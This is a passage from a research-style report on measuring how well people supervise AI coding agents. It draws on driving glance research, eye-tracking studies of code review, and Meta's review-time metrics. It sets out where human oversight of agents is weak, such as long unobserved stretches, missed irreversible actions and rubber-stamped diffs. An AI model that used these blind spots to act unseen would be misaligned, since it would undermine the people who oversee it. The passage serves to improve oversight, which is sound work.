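| Share of the run out of view | 75% | 75% | 95% |
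| Longest unobserved stretch | 310 s | 30 s | 195 s |
| Irreversible actions in view | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| In view during the 10 s before those actions | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| Unread edits at the end | 36 | 30 | 54 |

Each of the three comes out best on at least one measure. The share of time out of view doesn't distinguish the first developer from the one who checks regularly, because it ignores when they looked. Regular checks do best on the longest unobserved stretch. The length of that stretch limits how far an agent can go wrong before somebody can notice, which is what matters when mistakes build up slowly and the developer can still reverse them. Regular checks can't be relied on to catch a deletion that takes a second, and in this run they miss all three irreversible actions.

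The developer who relies on alerts sees every irreversible action but has time to read only six of the 60 edits, and so may not know enough to tell whether a deletion is a mistake. The lead-up to an action also matters, because a person who looks up as the command runs can't stop it. But the result for the lead-up depends on the chosen window. Over 30 seconds instead of ten, regular checks score 28% and alerts 17%, which reverses their order.

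We can't tell from these figures which of these developers supervises best. Driving researchers can check whether total glance time or the longest glance goes with more crashes. Nobody has made the equivalent check for agent supervision, so any weighting of these measures is a judgment about which kinds of mistake matter most.

### Why two seconds does not carry over

The two-second limit that American guidelines set for a single glance away from the road makes sense only for a vehicle at speed, so it does not transfer to agent supervision. A car traveling at 100 km/h covers about 56 meters in two seconds, which may be more than the distance to the car in front.

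European rules already vary the limit with speed. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a car's distraction warning system must alert a driver who looks down, for example at their lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. From 20 km/h up to 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. A car travels about 49 meters in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h, and about 33 meters in 6 seconds at 20 km/h.

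How much a driver needs to look at the road depends on more than speed. Researchers can estimate it by briefly blocking drivers' view, such as with glasses that turn opaque. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) covers 57 such studies. In one, drivers on a straight road stayed within a strip about five meters wide for almost eight seconds after their view was blocked. Drivers who could choose when to drive without seeing did so less at higher speeds, in narrower lanes and on sharper curves, and individuals differed widely. Kujala et al. conclude that this variation casts doubt on any general threshold for glance length.

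The National Academies study of rear-end crashes attributes the danger to a mismatch between the length of the glance and how quickly the situation changes during it. A glance is perfectly safe only if the driver has left enough margin for a sudden change. The same idea applies to supervising agents, and it shows why a fixed time limit would not work for them. A car's speed changes gradually, which limits how much can happen in two seconds. An agent in a sandbox with a copy of the code might run for an hour without being able to harm anything, while one with access to a live database could empty a table before a person could read the command. A two-second limit would be far too strict for the first agent and too lax for the second.

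To set a threshold for agents, researchers would also have to compare harmful incidents with similar runs in which nothing went wrong, using records of what was on the person's screen before each incident. SHRP 2 provides comparable data for driving crashes, but agent review has no equivalent dataset.

The task-completion time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress, also does not measure how long an agent can safely remain unattended, as Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that an AI system completes with 50% success. A system with a four-hour horizon fails at half of four-hour tasks. The four hours are the time a person would need, and the agent might do damage in the first minute. The tasks in the tests are also relatively tidy.

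### Minimum required attention

*Minimum Required Attention* (Kircher and Ahlström, 2017) proposes an alternative to time thresholds. Under this theory, a driver is attentive when they take in enough information to meet the demands of the situation, even if their picture of it is incomplete. Drivers can reduce those demands, for example by slowing down. A driver who takes in too little is inattentive, whether or not they are doing something else at the time. For example, adjusting the radio on an empty road does not make a driver inattentive if they have already checked everything that needs checking.

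The theory is partly a response to hindsight bias. *Inattention and Uncertainty in the Predictive Brain* gives the example of a driver who fails to give way to a cyclist while turning, and crashes. People conclude that the driver was not paying enough attention, but this explains nothing unless attentiveness can be defined independently of the crash. Kircher and Ahlström want to set the criteria beforehand. Kircher said in Medical Xpress' *How much attention do drivers need to pay?* (2016) that researchers can then check behavior in real time "instead of having to wait for a crash".

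Ahlström and colleagues apply the theory to an intersection where the driver plans to go straight ahead and must give way to traffic on the main road. The theory specifies two target areas, the main road to the left and to the right, and a zone on the approach within which the driver must check both. This applies even if no one is coming, because seeing that the road is empty also informs the driver. Suppose the driver looks right and sees a cyclist riding away. A researcher who codes glances by direction records a look to the right, and one who codes by target records a cyclist. Under minimum required attention, the glance counts as a check for traffic from the right, and the driver still has to check the left.

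The measures for a running agent in the earlier table are of the first kind, since they record only whether the person had the pane in view. A measure based on minimum required attention would start from a list of what the person needs to know before a decision:

Coverage = required items inspected before the decision / required items

For the membership club's billing function, the list might include the refund rule in the task description, the lines that compute the total, the result of a test containing a refund, and any commands that changed something outside the code. A reviewer who inspected all of these except the refund test would score 75%. Unlike a record of nine minutes spent on the diff, this measure would show how much of the list they had inspected and which item they had missed.

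This measure suits all three supervision settings, because the zone can end at the approval click, the irreversible action or the merge. It also allows for quick checks of familiar commands, since half a second may be enough if the only thing to check in a routine test command is that its text has not changed. It also separates failures of the person from failures of the system around them. A developer can't check what a script will do if the prompt shows only its name, just as a driver can't check a side street hidden behind a wall.

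The closest test of such a measure comes from process control. In Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, and the other 14 had to find the fault themselves. The readings needed to check a diagnosis were hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers determined in advance which readings were necessary for each fault. Simple faults required two, and the most complex also required the student to intervene in the system. The measure was the share of these necessary checks that a student made before ordering a repair.

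While the aid was reliable, students made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, with no significant decline during the experiment. They looked at fewer of the other relevant readings over time. Counting everything they opened would have made them seem increasingly careless, although they had mostly dropped unnecessary checks. This is good evidence for measuring what people inspect instead of how much they inspect.

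Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Without the aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so their checking was perfect by the coverage measure. But the students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

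Minimum required attention therefore transfers better than a time threshold, but mainly as a way to identify inadequate review. A reviewer who skipped a required item lacked information they needed, but viewing every item only gives them the chance to notice a problem. Ahlström and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in driving, where there is no straightforward way to tell when a driver has looked at something enough. Comparing review time with the person's usual pace may still help. It is also harder to tell which parts of an agent's output someone inspected. Manzey and colleagues could see what people inspected because each click revealed one reading, while opening a file in a diff may put a hundred lines on the screen at once.

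### Who decides what a reviewer needs to see

On the road, most of the requirements come from traffic rules, road layout and the driver's destination. In the space capsule, only nine kinds of malfunction were possible, so the researchers could list the necessary checks for each. A coding agent can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed, and the list can't include everything. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a proposal for displaying how an agent's changes affect a project's structure, cites an argument that showing all of an agent's activity is infeasible and that useful visibility depends on the user, the task and the context.

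One option is to let reviewers decide what they need to see. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said they check the file named in a permission request, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. These habits are sensible but don't amount to a standard. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants made only generic checks in 23 of the 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden fault, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. Reviewers who don't know what could go wrong are unlikely to know what they need to see.

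The agent, or the company that makes it, could also draw up the list. The agent has the fullest record of what it did, and a summary of the risky parts would save the reviewer time, but an agent that overlooked refunds is likely to leave them off the list too.

The organization that uses the agent can set some requirements in advance by type of action. For example, it can require people to see the full path and whether a backup exists before they approve a deletion. Similar rules already govern when an agent should stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests asking a person if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set limit. These rules determine when a person must look, but the organization would still have to specify what they must look at. For driving, Kujala and colleagues similarly suggest starting with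 the fixed requirements that come from road layout and traffic rules. Requirements that depend on surrounding traffic are harder to establish, as are those that depend on the details of a programming task.

Zhu and Cai distinguish between the person or institution that delegates a task, the operator who approves the agent's actions, and the people affected. In the billing example, the club delegates, the developer operates, and the members lose money if refunds go missing. The club has the best claim to set the minimum because it chose the goal and answers to the members. The developer can add checks that only someone who knows the code would think of.

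Even a good list can miss faults if it is written before anyone knows what is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues knew which evidence would expose each fault because they had planted the faults. In ordinary work, the club could require a test for every rule in the task description, including the refund rule, but not for a rule that nobody had thought to write down.

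## Eye-tracking of people reviewing code

A list of what a reviewer needs to see is useful only if someone can check what the reviewer looked at. Software can record that a file was open, but not which lines the reviewer read. An eye tracker can usually narrow this down to a few lines. Researchers have used eye trackers to study code review since at least 2006, almost always in the laboratory. Some recent experiments use code that came from an AI system, or that participants believed did.

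### From an eye to a line of code

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film its reflection on the cornea, the clear layer at the front. When the eye turns, the reflection shifts relative to the center of the pupil, and software uses that shift to estimate where the person is looking. *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants either wear the tracker on their head or sit in front of one attached to the monitor.

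Before a session, the participant looks at a series of points on the screen, usually 5, 9 or 13. This calibration links the camera's measurements to known screen positions. The researcher then checks the remaining error and repeats the calibration if it is too large. Accuracy is lower away from the calibration points and worsens during the session as people shift in their seats or the light changes.

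This gradual error, called drift, is especially troublesome with code because the lines are close together. At 70 cm from the screen, an error of one degree puts the estimated gaze about 1.2 cm from where the person is looking, or roughly two lines of code in an ordinary font. To limit the problem, researchers can enlarge the text and recalibrate often. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 20-point type and calibrated the tracker before each 20-minute task. Correcting drift afterwards is difficult. Grabinger and colleagues report that most algorithms for doing this with code are less than 70% accurate. General-purpose algorithms assume that people read line by line from the top, but programmers jump back and forth.

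An eye tracker's sampling rate is the number of measurements it takes per second, expressed in hertz (Hz). Webcam trackers typically reach 30 to 60 Hz, and research models reach up to 1,200 Hz. At 60 Hz, the rate Tang and colleagues used, a 200-millisecond fixation produces about 12 measurements and a 50-millisecond saccade produces only about three. At that rate, a tracker can time a fixation and measure the distance to the next one, but it can't follow the movement between them in detail.

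Software then groups the measurements into fixations, for example by finding moments when the eye moves slowly or stays within a small area. Researchers choose the minimum length of a fixation. Tang and colleagues counted fixations of more than 200 milliseconds, while *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, an early study by Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, used a minimum of 50 milliseconds. A lower minimum picks up more brief looks, so fixation figures from studies with different minimums are not directly comparable.

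Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest to connect fixations to the code. An area can be a word, a line, a function, or a whole file of tests. Smaller areas give more detail but are more sensitive to slight drift in the recorded gaze position.

Scrolling complicates this, because the same spot on the screen shows different code from one moment to the next. Uwano and colleagues wrote a program that recorded every movement of the scroll bar and converted each gaze position into a line number. The calculation is essentially this:

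Line number = lines scrolled past + whole part of [(gaze height − top of code pane) / line height] + 1

Suppose the code pane starts 100 pixels below the top of the screen, each line is 20 pixels high, and the person looks at a point 310 pixels from the top of the screen. That point is 210 pixels, or 10.5 lines, below the top of the pane, so they are looking at the eleventh visible line. If they have scrolled past 40 lines, it is line 51 of the file. The software Tang and colleagues used also identified the word at that position and the statement and function it belonged to.

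Edits are harder for eye-tracking software to handle than scrolling. If an agent inserts ten lines near the top of a file while someone is reading further down, line 51 becomes line 61. *gazel* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents software that follows pieces of code as they change, with over 99% accuracy in simulations. Grabinger and colleagues say that most commercial eye-tracking software can't reliably handle even scrolling, and they consider tracking edits an unsolved problem.

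### Interpreting the measures

With the gaze matched to the code, researchers can calculate several measures, none of which has a single meaning.

| Measure | Calculation | Usual interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | Sum of all fixations in an area | Attention to that code | The code is confusing |
| Share of gaze time | Gaze time in an area / gaze time on all the code | Importance to the reader | The reader hardly looked at the rest |
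| Average saccade length | Mean distance between one fixation and the next | Long saccades mean skimming | The reader is comparing distant lines |
| Revisits | Number of returns to an area after leaving it | Checking | The reader lost the thread |
| Order of reading | Sequence of areas looked at | The reader's strategy | The layout of the file |

*Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (Su and McMillan, 2026) uses the share of gaze time because it allows comparisons between fast and slow readers. This is also a weakness when judging a review, because a person who spends two seconds of a four-second review on the billing function's refund rule gets the same score as one who spends a minute of a two-minute review on it.

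Total fixation time keeps that difference but depends heavily on how readable the code is. *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort* reports that programmers made more and longer fixations on Java code after researchers had introduced problems with its source reputation, readability and organization. But Park and colleagues found that total review time did not depend on whether the code was logically correct. Neat but faulty code may therefore get less attention than clumsy code that works. This matters for AI output because 11 of the 28 participants in Tang and colleagues' study praised the style and readability of AI-generated code that was full of bugs.

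### Code labeled as AI-generated

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people look at code differently when they think an AI system wrote it. The participants were 32 practitioners from 20 organizations in two European countries, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes for each file. They could approve the request, comment on it or ask for changes, but had no tests to run.

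People wrote all of the code. The researchers adapted it from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to rule out help from ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In two of each participant's four files, they falsely labeled one or two passages as generated by an AI tool. The tool was fictional, so participants had no prior opinion of it. Each label also gave a date and the supposed prompt, and the editor highlighted the whole passage.

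The experiment used seven such passages, from 2 to 25 lines long. Some participants saw a given passage with its label and others saw it without, so the researchers could compare how people looked at identical code. They also varied the order of the files.

Participants spent more time fixating on labeled code. The estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% credible interval (a range with a 95% probability of containing the effect, under the researchers' statistical model) of 0.09 to 0.56. Taken alone, this is about 39% more fixation time (9% to 75%), but the effect varied by passage. The label added around 5 seconds, or 33%, on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to review, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference on very short passages. The intervals for individual passages were wide, so 60% is best read as the top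 of an uncertain range.

Saccade length did not change with the label, which had an estimated effect of 0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.10). Saccades averaged between 85 and 110 pixels with or without it. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading and long ones as skimming. They conclude that participants spent more time on labeled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

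In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, though they still tended to look briefly at the prompt or the labeled code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more watched for poor style, and those who trusted it less checked the logic. The researchers found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished these 12 from the rest, so reviewers can apparently look at the same code in much the same way while checking for different things.

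Fourteen participants also used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched, while others read the prompt first as an explanation. The label gave them a description of what the code was supposed to do, which the unlabeled version lacked. Some of the extra time may have come from using this description and not from suspicion of AI. One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right but still spent longer on the labeled code.

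### Saccade length as a sign of thoroughness

Short saccades are a poor sign that someone is reading code thoroughly. The idea that they indicate thorough reading comes from research on ordinary text, where people who skim make longer jumps. To check whether the billing function subtracts refunds, a careful reviewer has to make long saccades from the rule in the task description to the line that computes the total, and perhaps on to the place where the program marks a charge as refunded. Someone who reads the function word by word without looking at the rule makes short saccades and is likely to miss the fault.

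Khojah and colleagues measured saccades only within each passage, so they left out jumps to the rest of the file. Average saccade length also can't show whether someone reread a passage. A person who reads a passage twice in the same way makes saccades of the same length both times, but looks at it for twice as long and may notice more the second time. A second reading would therefore produce the pattern that Khojah and colleagues found, which was more fixation time with unchanged saccades. People also make shorter saccades when they struggle with a text, which makes saccade length harder to interpret.

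The researchers planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, so the experiment could have tested whether saccade length indicates thoroughness. But they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and did not score which faults each person found. We therefore don't know whether people with shorter saccades found more faults, or whether the extra time on labeled code helped. The data support "more time" in the paper's title much better than "same scrutiny".

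### Gaze and the faults people find

Other studies did measure performance. Uwano and colleagues gave five graduate students six short C programs, each with one planted logical fault. A review ended when the student found the fault or after five minutes. The students tended to read the whole program quickly before concentrating on particular parts, and looked at about 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. The researchers called this first reading the scan and measured it as the time a student took to read 80% of the non-blank lines. Students who spent too little time on the scan tended to take longer to find the fault.

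This suggests that the order of reading matters as well as the total time. But the result is based on 27 usable reviews of programs no longer than 23 lines. The students also knew that each program contained exactly one fault and had to keep looking for it. A person reviewing an agent's pull request doesn't know whether anything is wrong and can approve it at any point.

Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues that found a correlation between the time people fixated on faulty code and the number of bugs they found. Looking longer may have helped them find the bugs, or they may have kept looking because they had noticed something odd and wanted to work out what was wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count only the looks that came before the reviewer became suspicious, and that moment is hard to identify. The measure also requires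 knowing where the fault is, so nobody could use it to judge an ordinary review in progress.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) showed people patches (small code changes that fix a problem) labelled as written by either a human or a machine, though automatic repair tools had produced all of them. Saccade length did not differ significantly between the two labels, as in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, but reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written. A measure of total time would miss this shift. Whether the shift helps depends on the tests. If the billing function's tests contain no refund, reading them helps only a reviewer who notices that the refund case is missing.

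Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence that looking more can go with better results. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code that Copilot had generated, and asked them to find and repair the bugs. They told half the participants where the code came from. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized an AI system had written it.

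The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% in the other group (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time). Their total fixation time per task was also longer, at 254 seconds compared with 207 (p = 0.05), but they spent less time on the instructions, at 49 seconds compared with 67. They also seemed to use search tools to trace code more often and get more help from Copilot, but these differences were less certain.

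These results don't show that looking longer caused the better repairs. Knowing that AI had written the code may have led people both to look longer and to expect certain kinds of mistakes, and the help from Copilot may have mattered too. The researchers also compared each person's success with how they divided their looking time between code and comments. The correlation was 0.10 (p = 0.07), which would account for about 1% of the variation in success, far too little to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

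In another experiment, a different label also increased fixation time, but without a clear gain in accuracy. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, asked 37 students to review six Java patches each, some labeled high priority and others low priority. Total fixation time was 271 seconds for high-priority patches and 236 for low-priority ones. Accuracy was 70% and 63%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 222 reviews in all, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the extra looking may have helped considerably or not at all.

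The two labels may work differently because "AI-generated" suggests what kind of mistake to expect, while "high priority" suggests only that a mistake would matter. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants said they expected logic errors more than syntax errors from AI-generated code. No experiment has compared the two labels on the same code, so this is just a possible explanation.

### Why inline suggestions are different

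The shortest viewing times come from research on inline suggestions, the code that an assistant such as Copilot proposes inside the editor as someone types. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) recorded the gaze and editing of 35 professional and student developers. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at each of the others for about 0.9 seconds on average and used fewer than a quarter of them, so at most about one suggestion in eight was both looked at and used.

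The same three researchers explain in *PosEyeDOM* (2026) that these suggestions are difficult to study because they appear and disappear quickly, move when the page scrolls, and may never become part of the file. An eye tracker can record where someone looked, but researchers also need to know whether a suggestion was there at that moment. The three built a browser extension that logs each suggestion's position, content and timing, so that software can match these records to the gaze data.

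These numbers are a poor standard for how people review agents' work. A developer who ignores an inline suggestion and keeps typing has in effect rejected it, so it never enters the code. Ignoring suggestions can also be sensible. DORA, Google's research program on software development, describes a UC Berkeley study in which student developers accepted AI help with mechanical tasks but largely ignored suggestions when they had to interpret complex code. But an agent's finished diff already contains the changes, so a reviewer who approves it without looking lets unread code through.

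The 0.9 seconds also reflect a different task from reviewing an agent's diff. A developer halfway through a line usually has some idea of what should come next and can quickly see whether the suggestion matches, while a reviewer may be seeing the whole solution for the first time. A person can make three or four fixations of ordinary length in 0.9 seconds. That may be enough to judge the end of a line, but not to check a function that handles approved, refunded and cancelled charges.

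### Unread code and misunderstood code

Gaze data are most conclusive when they show that someone did not look. If a reviewer approves a diff but the tracker recorded no fixations near one of its functions, the reviewer almost certainly did not check that function during the session.

The conclusion still depends on a good recording. Uwano and colleagues discarded any review in which more than 30% of the measurements were invalid, but a short look can be lost in a much smaller gap. Drift can also shift a recorded fixation to the wrong line. People see sharply only within an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, but they can make out some of the surrounding text. It is therefore safer to conclude that a reviewer skipped a whole function than a single line between two they read. The reviewer may also have read the code earlier in another window.

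As with drivers, gaze data can't show that reviewers took in what they looked at. Grabinger and colleagues warn that the mind sometimes wanders. Even a reviewer who concentrates on the right line may not realize that it leaves out refunds.

When researchers have planted a fault, eye-tracking can at least help explain why a reviewer missed it, which a count of missed faults can't do. A reviewer who never looked at the faulty line might have found the fault in a smaller diff, while one who studied the line for a minute and approved it would probably benefit more from a test that includes a refund.

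Eye-tracking is impractical for everyday supervision. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention*, describe collecting eye-tracking data as complex and costly. Experimenters control the lighting, seat participants carefully and recalibrate between tasks, which would be burdensome for someone who approves agent actions all day. The equipment also doesn't work for everyone. Gaze data can reveal a person's health, tiredness, drug use and skills, so an employer who collected it could learn much more than whether someone had read a diff.

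Some researchers are trying to use gaze outside controlled experiments. *GazePrinter* (2026) mentions iReview, a prototype by Hijazi and colleagues that predicts the quality of a code review from the reviewer's gaze and heart rate. In *GazeCopilot* (2025), Elfares, Çalikli and Khamis feed live gaze data into the instructions given to a coding assistant. Su and McMillan instead train a model to predict which words in a piece of code people will look at, using data from three experiments with 21, 10 and 10 programmers. Such a model might help designers decide what to display prominently, but it can't show where a particular reviewer actually looked.

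A more practical use of eye-tracking is to test cheaper measures, such as software logs. Researchers could record both gaze and logs while people review diffs with planted faults, and calculate how often the log records a function as viewed when the reviewer never fixated on it. Tang and colleagues already recorded gaze alongside scrolling, file switches and edits, so the equipment for such a study exists. The error rate might be higher at an ordinary desk, where people have more distractions, but employers would have some basis for interpreting their logs without tracking anyone's eyes.

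## Time spent viewing a diff

Few reviewers work with an eye tracker, but most read diffs on a web page that can log when they opened it, whether it was in view and how far they scrolled. Software can use these logs to estimate dwell time, or how long a person apparently viewed the diff. Meta has used dwell time to check that its efforts to speed up reviews don't lead to rubber-stamping.

### How software estimates viewing time without a camera

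The browser provides two of the signals, visibility and focus. A page is visible when it is on the screen, and stops being visible when the reviewer switches tabs or minimizes the window. It has focus when its window receives keyboard input. If the reviewer types in a chat window next to the diff, the diff is visible but not in focus.

Software can use the scroll position and each changed line's location on the page to calculate which lines were on screen and for how long. Eye-tracking researchers use the same calculation for scrolling code, but without gaze data it can narrow attention down only to a screenful of lines.

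A page can be visible and in focus while the reviewer is at lunch. Software therefore also logs input events, such as key presses, clicks, mouse movements and scrolling, and stops the clock when none has arrived for a set time, called the idle cutoff. In Lämmel, Kerber and Praza (2020), in *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on*, the proposed measure of reviewing time at Facebook draws on comments, decisions, clicks, typing and scrolling. A simple version of the calculation is:

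Active viewing time = sum of the gaps between successive inputs, each capped at the idle cutoff, while the page is visible and in focus

Suppose a developer submits a pull request at 9:00 and a colleague opens it at 13:00. The colleague scrolls after 20, 50 and 80 seconds, then studies one function without touching anything until they scroll again at 180 seconds. At 200 seconds they switch to another tab. They return ten minutes later and approve the change after another 15 seconds.

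The colleague had the diff in front of them for 215 seconds. With an idle cutoff of 60 seconds, the software counts only 175, because it cuts off part of the long pause. A 30-second cutoff gives 145. A five-minute cutoff gives the correct 215, but it would also give 215 if the colleague had been away from the screen during the pause. Viewing times from two companies are therefore comparable only if both use the same cutoff.

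### Most of the time in review is waiting

Many published figures for review time include more than the time a reviewer spends viewing the diff. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) uses time-to-merge, the time from publishing a code change to merging it. Meta's "Time In Review" excludes periods when the author is reworking the code but includes the wait for a reviewer.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
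|---|---|---|
| Time-to-merge | Everything from submission to merge | At least 4 hours 13 minutes |
| Time In Review | Waiting for review and being reviewed | About 4 hours 13 minutes |
| Active viewing time | Time with the diff apparently in use | About 3 minutes |

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median review at Meta takes 2.5 hours from publication. Elapsed time mostly reflects queues, meetings and time zones rather than reading time. A change submitted on Friday evening, for example, may sit unopened until Monday.

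### Eyeball Time at Meta

In early 2021, Meta's median pull request spent only a few hours in review, but reviews in the slowest quarter could take up to a day longer. Engineers whose slowest reviews took longer were also less satisfied with the process. Meta tried to shorten Time In Review, but acknowledged in a 2022 post that a push for speed could encourage rubber-stamping. It therefore added a second metric, "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. If reviewers began approving changes without reading them, Eyeball Time should fall.

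One of the tools it tested was Nudgebot, which picks out the reviewers most likely to respond to an overdue pull request and sends them a chat message. In the experiment, average Time In Review fell by 7%, and the share of pull requests waiting more than three days fell by 12%. The post gives no Eyeball Time result, so it doesn't show whether reviewers read less carefully after a nudge.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized trials of software that suggests reviewers to the author of a change, and includes results for viewing time. In each trial, Meta randomly assigned either pull requests or authors to the old system or the new one. It measured viewing time as the time reviewers spent on the review page, and decided in advance that it should not fall.

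| Trial | What changed | Size | Time In Review | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | More accurate suggestions | 82,000 pull requests | No significant change | No significant change (p = 0.58) |
| Winter 2023 | Suggestions that favor less busy reviewers | 28,000 authors | No significant change | No significant change (p = 0.85) |
| Spring 2023 | One named reviewer when the author had asked only a team | 12,500 authors | Down 11.6% | No significant change (p = 0.37) |

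The third trial is the most relevant because reviews finished sooner without a measurable drop in viewing time. The likely reason is that changes sent to a whole team had been sitting untouched while each member assumed someone else would take them. If so, most of the time saved was waiting time, which a company can cut without asking anyone to read faster.

But finding no significant change doesn't show that viewing time stayed the same. Rigby and colleagues publish only p-values for viewing time, which don't show how large a fall the trials could have missed. An average can also hide a small number of very bad reviews. If reviewers spend five minutes on each pull request, and then one review in 20 becomes a ten-second approval, the average falls by only 4.8%.

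A later pair of trials gives an idea of whether Meta would notice a fall of that size. Maddila and colleagues tested a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes code to address it. In October and November 2024, reviewers who could see these AI-written fixes spent 6.7% longer looking at each pull request than the control group. (The 6.7% is from the results table. The text gives 5.5%, which in the table is the rise in Time In Review.) Meta withdrew the feature because reviews were taking longer. Feedback from engineers suggested that reviews took longer because reviewers felt they had to check the AI's code before accepting a change.

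In the second trial, the fixes stayed collapsed on the reviewer's page, and only authors saw them in full. Viewing time was 1.24% above the control group's (p = 0.66), which implies a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points either way. The trial could therefore easily have missed a 4.8% fall, and it doesn't entirely rule out a rise as large as the one in the first trial.

These trials also show that a change in viewing time can mean different things. Meta treated a fall as the warning sign when it tested reviewer suggestions, but a rise when it tested AI-written fixes. Reviewers spent longer on the page in 2024 because it had more to check, so the extra time doesn't show that they read the author's code more carefully.

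Review can also improve without taking much longer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta assigned an extra, well-qualified reviewer to changes that a model had ranked among the riskiest 5%. Meta also asked authors for a reason if they tried to merge without resolving the warning. In a randomized trial on more than 15,000 such changes, people wrote more comments and made more revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured risk using the model's own score rather than a count of real incidents, but the result suggests that who reviews a change can matter more than how long they take.

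### Adjusting for the size of the change

Larger changes take longer to review, so ninety seconds is plenty of time for a corrected spelling mistake but very little for a new payment system. SmartBear, which sells a code review tool, has taken this into account since 2006. According to Rigby and colleagues, its tool tracks viewing time to identify reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size.

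Suppose a reviewer approves 400 changed lines after 90 seconds of active viewing. The lines are spread over ten files and form 30 sections, each a group of neighboring changed lines. The reviewer opened four of the files, and nine of the sections appeared on screen.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per changed line | 90 / 400 | 0.225 |
| Changed lines per hour | 400 / (90 / 3,600) | 16,000 |
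| Share of changed files opened | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Share of changed sections seen | 9 / 30 | 30% |

Published recommendations for code inspection call for a far slower pace, but they were written for an earlier way of working. In the process Michael Fagan formalized in 1976, authors and reviewers met in person to review finished work. Later guidelines in that tradition usually allowed a few hundred lines an hour. In 2009, Kemerer and Paulk found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective pace for programmers reviewing work individually, and SmartBear has advised staying below about 500. At those rates, 400 lines would take between 48 minutes and two hours, so the reviewer in the example went 32 to 80 times faster than recommended.

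That comparison is a little unfair because the old rates apply to careful reading of human-written code, often without the automated tests that now catch many simple faults. More recently, Khojah and colleagues tracked practitioners' gaze. Fixation times on two passages without an AI label work out at about 2.5 seconds per line for the shorter passage and one second per line for the longer one. These are rates of 1,440 and 3,600 lines an hour, counting only the time the practitioners' eyes rested on those passages. The reviewer in the example spent 0.225 seconds per line, which is more than four times as fast as the quicker of these rates and allows about one fixation per line.

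We can therefore be confident that this reviewer did not read all 400 lines. Coverage measures show which parts they missed. If the function that subtracts refunds was in one of the 21 sections that never appeared on screen, the reviewer didn't check it on that page.

A reviewer can bring 100% of the sections into view without reading them, by scrolling from top to bottom in five seconds. Software can require a section to stay in view for a minimum time, such as one second per changed line, but any such minimum is arbitrary until someone tests it against the faults reviewers find. The number of files opened is also uninformative in tools that put every file on a single page.

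Seconds per line also makes reviews of small changes look more careful than they are. A person needs a few seconds to find and click the approve button, so even a careless approval of a one-line change may score three seconds per line. But that line might switch off a password check, and the reviewer might need ten minutes to work out what depends on that check.

### What agent-written code does to review

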